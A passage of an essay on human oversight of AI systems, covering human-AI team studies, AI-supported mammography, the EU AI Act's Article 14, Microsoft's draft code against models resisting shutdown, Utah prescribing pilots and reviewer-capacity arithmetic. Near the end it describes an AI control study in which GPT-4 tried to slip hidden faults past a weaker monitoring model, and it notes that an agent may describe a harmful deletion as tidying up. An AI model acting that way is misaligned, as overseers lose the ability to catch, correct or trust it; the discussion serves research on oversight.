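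Her own proposal is to allocate tasks according to uncertainty. Machines should do well-practised tasks for which they have reliable sensors and clear feedback, and people become more useful as the situation gets harder to determine. Driverless mining trucks, a good case for automation, are so consistent that engineers had to program some variation into their routes to stop them wearing ruts in the road. In 2014 she thought computer vision was too weak for a driverless car to follow a traffic officer's gestures. Driverless taxis have since made much of her pessimism about vision outdated, but a designer can still use her criterion because it depends on how good the sensors are now.

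### When a pair does worse than its better half

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different kinds of score, the paper compares them using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores.

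Human-AI pairs did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pair did better than about 74 per cent of unaided people. But pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, with a g of −0.23 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The 0.64 may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. They found no sign of such bias in the comparison with the better of the two.

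Results varied widely around the averages. When people were better than the AI, pairs did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Pairs did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks with a fixed set of answers (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better when they had to create something (g = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Explaining the AI's advice or stating its confidence made no significant difference.

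One set of experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Even a little bad judgment about this can reduce accuracy. If the mistakes of the person and the AI are unrelated, they will disagree on about 48 hotel reviews in every hundred, and the AI will be right on 33 of those. Someone who overrules it at random on 11 of the 48 will change about eight right answers to wrong ones and correct about three wrong ones. That alone would lower the pair's accuracy from 73 per cent to 69.

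These results are already partly out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) rightly notes that the experiments came before the most capable language models and mostly used systems that only sort items into categories, which limits what we can learn from them about current systems.

Newer studies mostly find that AI outperforms people. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 did hardly better than those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared a small language model, GPT-5-mini, with untrained people on 1,886 questions about knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. The model scored about 19 points higher. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 per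 cent of the questions, so even choosing perfectly between their answers could have added no more than 8.9 points to the model's score. Choosing by how confident each was added 0.4 points.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks relevant to overseeing AI. They saw considerable room to improve accuracy by combining people with models, because the two made different mistakes, but on average the combinations they tried did only slightly better than whichever was more accurate alone. People who had help from an AI corrected fewer of its errors, even where their own accuracy rose.

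An AI's advice can make a person much more accurate and still leave them slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose an AI answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly. Working alone, a person correctly answers 600 of those 850 and 60 of the 150 that the AI gets wrong, or 66 per cent overall. With the AI's advice, the person correctly answers 800 of the 850 but only 40 of the 150, or 84 per cent overall, compared with the AI's 85 per cent.

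### The mammography trial

Results from Swedish breast screening are much more favourable. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI. The AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read the images, and helped them detect cancers.

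Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got a negative result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that, in earlier results from the trial, radiologists did 44 per cent less reading and found 29 per cent more cancers. If every examination had two readings without AI, the average with AI was 1.12, so about one examination in eight still went to two radiologists.

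The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent mostly reflects additional cancers found at screening. A cancer counted as missed if doctors diagnosed it between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 such cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cancers. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. So the AI group had about 80 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer missed. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have come to light after the two years, and some might never have made the woman ill. The fall in missed cancers was small enough to be due to chance, though the trial did establish that AI support was not worse by more than the 20 per cent its planners had allowed.

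The trial shows that AI helped radiologists. It had no group whose mammograms were read by AI alone, so it doesn't show whether adding radiologists improved on the AI's own results.

### Comparing cases instead of averages

The Swedish result and the meta-analysis therefore agree more than they seem to. Gommers and colleagues compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and Vaccaro and colleagues also found a large gain when they compared people with AI to people without it. Nobody knows how the radiologists with AI would have compared with the better of radiologists alone and AI alone.

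The work was also arranged differently. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the person had to judge each time whether to trust it. The Swedish system set how much of the radiologists' attention each examination got. Fewer than one woman in a hundred had cancer, and people are poor at watching for such rare signals, so directing the radiologists' attention is likely to help. Only three of the 106 experiments divided a task into parts in advance and gave each part to the person or the AI. Their average effect was 0.22, but the confidence interval of −0.42 to 0.87 is far too wide to show that planning the division works.

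A little algebra shows what a designer needs to know. Suppose an AI handles every case except a share s, which it passes to people. On those cases, people are right with probability h, and the AI would have been right with probability a. Compared with the AI alone,

gain in accuracy = s·(h − a)

If the AI hands people the 10 per cent of cases it is least sure of, and they get 60 per cent of those right where it would have got 50 per cent, combined accuracy rises by one percentage point. This gain doesn't depend on either side's overall accuracy, so people who are worse than the AI on average can still improve the result if they are better on the cases they receive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) applies this approach to fact-checking, using confidence to select the sentences people should judge and comparing ten ways of helping them do so.

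So a designer does need to compare people with machines, as Fitts's group believed, but not by their average performance over the whole job. Dekker and Woods are right that the comparison must also use people working in the new arrangement, because h may fall once they see only hard cases or read the AI's answer before forming their own. A designer therefore has to measure h in a trial instead of looking it up in a list.

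### The human column today

Machines now match or surpass people at much of what the 1951 list credited to human beings. They caught up early at detecting faint light or sound, and computers also store more information and find it faster. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou reported that computers could, under certain conditions, beat people at recognising faces, reading lips and answering general-knowledge questions. They still expected people to keep track of the overall situation by perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising.

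Those three abilities are no longer safe reasons to assign a task to a person. Machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning, since the system derives general rules from examples, and image classifiers recognize many patterns as well as specialists do. Coding agents improvise by finding another approach when a test fails. Machines still improvise less well in unfamiliar physical surroundings than in software.

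The change also weakens Jordan's case. A language model can handle a request nobody foresaw and may answer the same question differently the next time, so it has the flexibility and inconsistency that he thought set people apart from machines. A designer can no longer infer from the nature of people and machines that a person and such a model complement each other, and has to measure whether they do.

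Judgment was the last entry on the human side, and the one Fitts's group had called nebulous. When it means predicting something that can later be checked, researchers can score it, and statistical methods were competing with experts well before language models. Judgment can also mean deciding which outcome to prefer, such as how many unfair refusals a benefits office should accept to prevent one wrongful payment. That decision has no correct answer to score against, so a designer can't compare the clerk's accuracy with the computer's.

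## What each view implies for human oversight of automated systems today

An accuracy test cannot determine how many unfair refusals a benefits office should accept, so somebody has to be responsible for that decision. Lawmakers and companies increasingly respond by requiring human oversight, which gives a person the duty and the power to monitor an automated system, correct it and stop it. Their rules depend on assumptions about the overseer, much as the designs of wartime gunsights and radar sets depended on assumptions about the operator.

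### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help decide who gets a benefit. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as it stood in July 2026, requires the company that builds such a system (the provider) to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build the means of oversight into the system, tell the organisation that uses it (the deployer) what to put in place, or do both.

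Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", beginning with understanding the system's capacities and limitations and watching for anomalies. These duties suit a system whose limits are known to somebody. A ranking of job applicants does not show where it stops being reliable, and the provider may not know either. The paragraph also does not limit how long one person may watch or how many systems they may watch at once.

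The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since the doctors in Qazi's trial had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and planted errors still lowered their scores. Interface design can help more. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for instance by asking for their own answer first. People followed wrong suggestions less often than when the suggestions only came with explanations, but they rated the most helpful designs worst. A provider who lets customers pick the interface they like may therefore lose the safeguard.

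The overseer must next interpret the output correctly. A practitioner in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result. The overseer must then be free to disregard, override or reverse that result. The clerk whose refusals took six times as long as approvals had this freedom in theory but had little of it in practice. Article 26 helps make the freedom usable by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

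The last item is a stop button or similar means of bringing the system "to a halt in a safe state". This assumes that such a state exists, but an aircraft in flight has none. Read strictly, the clause would keep some automatic systems off the market, much as Bainbridge advised, though a provider could cite the words "as appropriate" to argue against that reading.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirms one mistaken match in ten, two independent checkers would both confirm one in a hundred. Under Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence, which might suit two colleagues at the same screen, both would confirm between five and six in a hundred. The rule's value therefore depends heavily on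 how independent the two checks are. If governments consider the second check disproportionate, the law also lets them drop it in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

Strictly, paragraph 4 requires a provider to make oversight possible, but no one has to show that overseers catch mistakes. Paragraph 1 is more demanding, since a regulator could read "effectively" as requiring evidence that they do.

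No regulator can enforce any of this yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the law's third annex, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. A system that meets an official standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, so in practice the standards will determine much of what oversight has to involve. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gained time. That description fits Article 14, which was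 postponed without any change to its wording.

### Obedient models and a shrinking check

Article 14 concerns what a person must be able to do, while Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, released in September 2026, concerns how the machine must behave. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), and its one overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, adds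 that they may not hide their reasoning. Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft. It planned to revise it after a public consultation and use the revised version from 2027.

The rule about breaches addresses Wiener's worry about a nominal victory on points, because a model that breaks the code to finish a job has failed at the job. The rule about shutdown gives people a working off switch. But Wiener also doubted that one machine could combine complete intelligence with complete obedience, and writing a rule down does not guarantee that training will instil it. Langosco's program worked as intended until somebody moved the coin. Microsoft would have to test its models in situations that differ from their training, including ones where shutdown would prevent them from finishing the task. Even with a perfectly obedient model, the overseer has to work out when to stop it, and if the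 model takes a thousand actions an hour, that means reading a thousand explanations, however clear they are.

Utah regulators have addressed the time reviewers spend reading by allowing human review to decrease in stages. In October 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health to run a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

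This is sensible for a mild condition and mild drugs, but a clean record in the early stages would be limited evidence of safety. Suppose the AI makes a harmful mistake with one patient in 1,000. The chance of no such mistake is about 90 per cent in the first 100 patients and 61 per cent in the first 500. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a clean run of 500 would rule out only rates above about one in 170. The physician might also have missed some mistakes. The company could test this by inserting a few prescriptions it knew to be wrong and counting how many the physician stopped, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons.

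Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, has higher stakes because the drugs treat conditions such as diabetes and depression. In a commentary summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, finds the safeguards meaningful. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals at the time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a first stage covering 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be considerably more thorough, followed by a random sample of about a tenth. With a sample that size, if ten harmful renewals went out, there would be a 35 per cent chance that reviewers saw none of them. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*,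 calls the scheme a flawed playbook and thinks people should be wary of it.

### What the early views would have a designer do

The early researchers would have given quite different advice about approving an AI agent's actions in a company's computer systems, a job many people now do.

An engineer of McRuer and Krendel's school would start with how fast the reviewer can respond. If a considered response takes 30 seconds, the agent should have to wait at least that long before doing anything irreversible, and an automatic check should handle whatever cannot wait. The display should show where the work is heading, such as the plan and the total number of files changed so far, so that the reviewer doesn't have to work this out from a list of single commands. The engineer would also follow Ashby in grouping warnings by the response they need.

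Swain would ask how many harmful actions the company can tolerate and work backwards. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions the agent attempts is harmful, and the company will accept one in 100,000. The checks then have to stop 99 per cent of the harmful actions. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent leaves 30 in every 100,000, so the company would need four reviewers in turn, and four would be enough only if their misses were unrelated. At this point most designers would look for a better agent or a different kind of check.

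Jordan would object to a job that consists only of approving an agent's actions, since clicking "approve" keeps nobody motivated or practised. He would want the reviewer to do some of the work, perhaps by setting the goals, writing the tests and handling unusual cases. Wiener would focus on the time before the agent starts, when people can state what it must not do and check whether it has learned that. He would not switch it on if neither its purpose nor the means of interrupting it were secure. Boguslaw and the Tavistock researchers would ask who chose the actions that need approval and how long a refusal takes. They would want reviewers to have a say in both, and in whether the company should use the agent at all.

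Much of this advice is compatible, but a designer cannot follow all of it. A designer who keeps to an error budget gives each case to whoever makes fewer mistakes, which leaves the person out of practice. In the claims office described earlier, lack of practice raised the clerk's mistakes from ten to 40 a month. Giving the clerk 1,000 ordinary claims a month that the machine would have got right adds ten mistakes, but prevents 30 if it keeps the clerk's skill up. In that case the error budget also supports giving the clerk the more interesting job, but a manager can only know this by measuring how quickly the skill fades, because this month's figures will show only the ten extra mistakes.

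A reviewer who sees only a short list of ranked warnings can respond quickly, as Birmingham and Taylor's operator could with a quickened display. But that reviewer has no way to notice when the ranking is wrong, and little basis for arguing that the company should change it. Giving reviewers the full record helps only if they have paid time to read it.

Wiener's advice also conflicts with giving overseers authority over the design. Once a shift of reviewers rewrites the agent's limits, the agent no longer has the purpose that was tested before it started. Yet the RAND crews and the composite miners did better because they could change things. One compromise would let reviewers tighten a limit at once but loosen it only after a new test. Microsoft's rule against resisting correction also raises the issue of authority, because a model that accepts every correction will serve whoever is entitled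 to correct it, and that may be the manager who made refusals slow.

### A reviewer with thirty seconds per action

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, and the reviewer needs 30 seconds to check one. The reviewer can check 120 an hour, or 12 per cent. If the reviewer picks them at random and catches 70 per cent of the errors they contain, the share of all errors caught is

0.12 × 0.70 = 0.084

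or about 8 per cent. With ten errors an hour, the reviewer catches fewer than one and nine or so go through. This is already generous, because it assumes that the reviewer never pauses and is as sharp in the eighth hour as in the first.

The company can slow the agent, direct the reviewer to the riskiest actions, or have a second program screen everything. The table uses invented but plausible figures.

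| Arrangement | Actions an hour | Actions the reviewer checks | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 1,000 | 120 | 8% |
| Agent slowed to a quarter or so | 240 | 120 | 35% |
| Agent slowed to the reviewer's pace | 120 | 120 | 70% |
| Riskiest actions first, if these hold 60% of errors | 1,000 | 120 | 42% |
| Screening that flags 90% of errors and 10% of sound actions | 1,000 | 108 | 63% |

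Slowing the agent is the only change that needs no new information about where the errors are. It suits work where waiting does little harm, such as tidying a database, but not stopping a cyberattack. It also reduces the agent's output by up to 88 per cent. Nine reviewers could check every action with the agent running at full speed, which may well be cheaper. In either case, people would read routine actions all day. Mackworth's observers began to miss signals during watches of this kind, so the 70 per cent would probably fall.

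Ranking by risk assumes that someone can predict which actions are likely to be wrong. If the ranking is useless, the top 120 actions hold 12 per cent of the errors and the reviewer is back at 8 per cent. The reviewer will not discover this from the ranked list, because nobody opens the actions that contain the missed errors. The remedy is to spend some of the time on random checks of low-ranked actions. At 20 an hour, a 40-hour week gives 800 checks. If one such action in 200 is wrong, the reviewer should catch about three errors a week, enough to show that low-ranked actions are not safe to ignore. The ranking also should not rely on the agent's own descriptions, since an agent that has misunderstood a deletion may well describe it as tidying up.

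Screening has the best result in the table, but that result is also the most fragile. With ten errors an hour, the program flags nine of them and 99 of the 990 sound actions, and the reviewer can check all 108 in 54 minutes. If it flagged 20 per cent of the sound actions instead, there would be 207 flags, the reviewer would have time for only 120, and the share of errors caught would drop from 63 per cent to 37. Screening does help the reviewer in one way, because about one flagged action in twelve is an error, compared with one in a hundred before screening, and people find common targets more reliably than rare ones.

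Screening also relies on the screening program and the agent making different mistakes, which is doubtful if one language model does both jobs. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested a way around this. They had GPT-4 write programs and try to slip hidden faults into some of them. A weaker model that they trusted rated how suspicious each program looked, and a limited number went to an expert for checking. Their better methods stopped most of the faults with little loss of useful work. However, GPT-4 also stood in for the human experts, so the study tested the screening but not how well people would check the programs.

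Each of these figures assumes that the reviewer sees an action before it takes effect. If a weekly check replaces an hourly one, as in the last stage of the Utah pilot, the arithmetic resembles that of Wiener's bottle factory. An agent running day and night at 1,000 actions an hour performs 168,000 actions between checks, and a fault that appears on the first day can affect nearly all of them.

### Who takes the blame

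When one of the unread actions does harm, investigators will find a person whose job was to oversee the agent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a failure in a complex automated system may take the blame for it, despite having had little control over it. She compares this to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology and its makers.

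One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators thought a lamp showed the valve's position, but it showed only whether the signal to open the valve was on. Another case is the 2009 Air France crash, after which much of the public discussion focused on what the pilots had done wrong.

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits her description closely. A test car that Uber had fitted with self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path, and that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. They listed Vasquez's inattention first among the causes and added that Uber had done too little to guard against the complacency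 the job produces. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Elish chose her cases, so they show that operators get blamed for a system's failures, but not how often. Operators can also be at fault, and Vasquez's phone use is hard to excuse. But the pattern is old. In 1943, accident reports blamed pilots for retracting their wheels on the runway, until Chapanis compared the cockpits. Article 14 could make the pattern worse, because a company that has trained its staff about automation bias can use the training record to blame an employee who trusts the system too much.

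The law offers some protection. The AI Act defines "operator" as the provider, the deployer and others in the supply chain, so most of its duties and penalties fall on organisations. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring its system during the 12-month pilot, and bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. These terms protect patients, but would not by themselves stop a company from blaming its reviewing physician.

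Removing all responsibility from overseers would be a mistake too. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less prone to automation bias. But accountability can only improve decisions that somebody has time to make. It would be fair to hold the reviewer in the example responsible for errors in the 120 actions they read, but not in the 880 they never opened.

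### Can an oversight rule make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they require oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot do well. He thinks these policies are worse than useless because they make it easier for an agency to adopt a system that should have been rejected. The agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by pointing out that a person has the final say. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show with evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then submit its case to public review and approval.

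Defenders of human oversight can point to cases where it has worked. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues examined the decisions of call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a computer's risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The workers did not know this, yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to nine points.

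Others accept much of Green's evidence but conclude that a rule should state what oversight needs. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions in 2024: the overseer must have enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, enough self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Courts can also disregard human involvement that is only nominal. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies heavily on it, even though someone at the lender formally decides.

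A larger test since then favours Green. In 2025 Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reported an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

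Sterz's conditions help identify how the Allegheny workers differed from these professionals. The workers knew what the caller had alleged, which the score left out, and their job was to protect children. The professionals had less reason to object to the AI's advice, and a course on automation bias would not have given them more. Boguslaw would have expected this, since the people who could have changed the professionals' incentives were their employers.

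Green's demand for evidence is also practical. An agency could plant known errors among its real cases and publish the share that reviewers catch at their normal workload, though this share would overstate their performance if they learned to recognise the planted cases.
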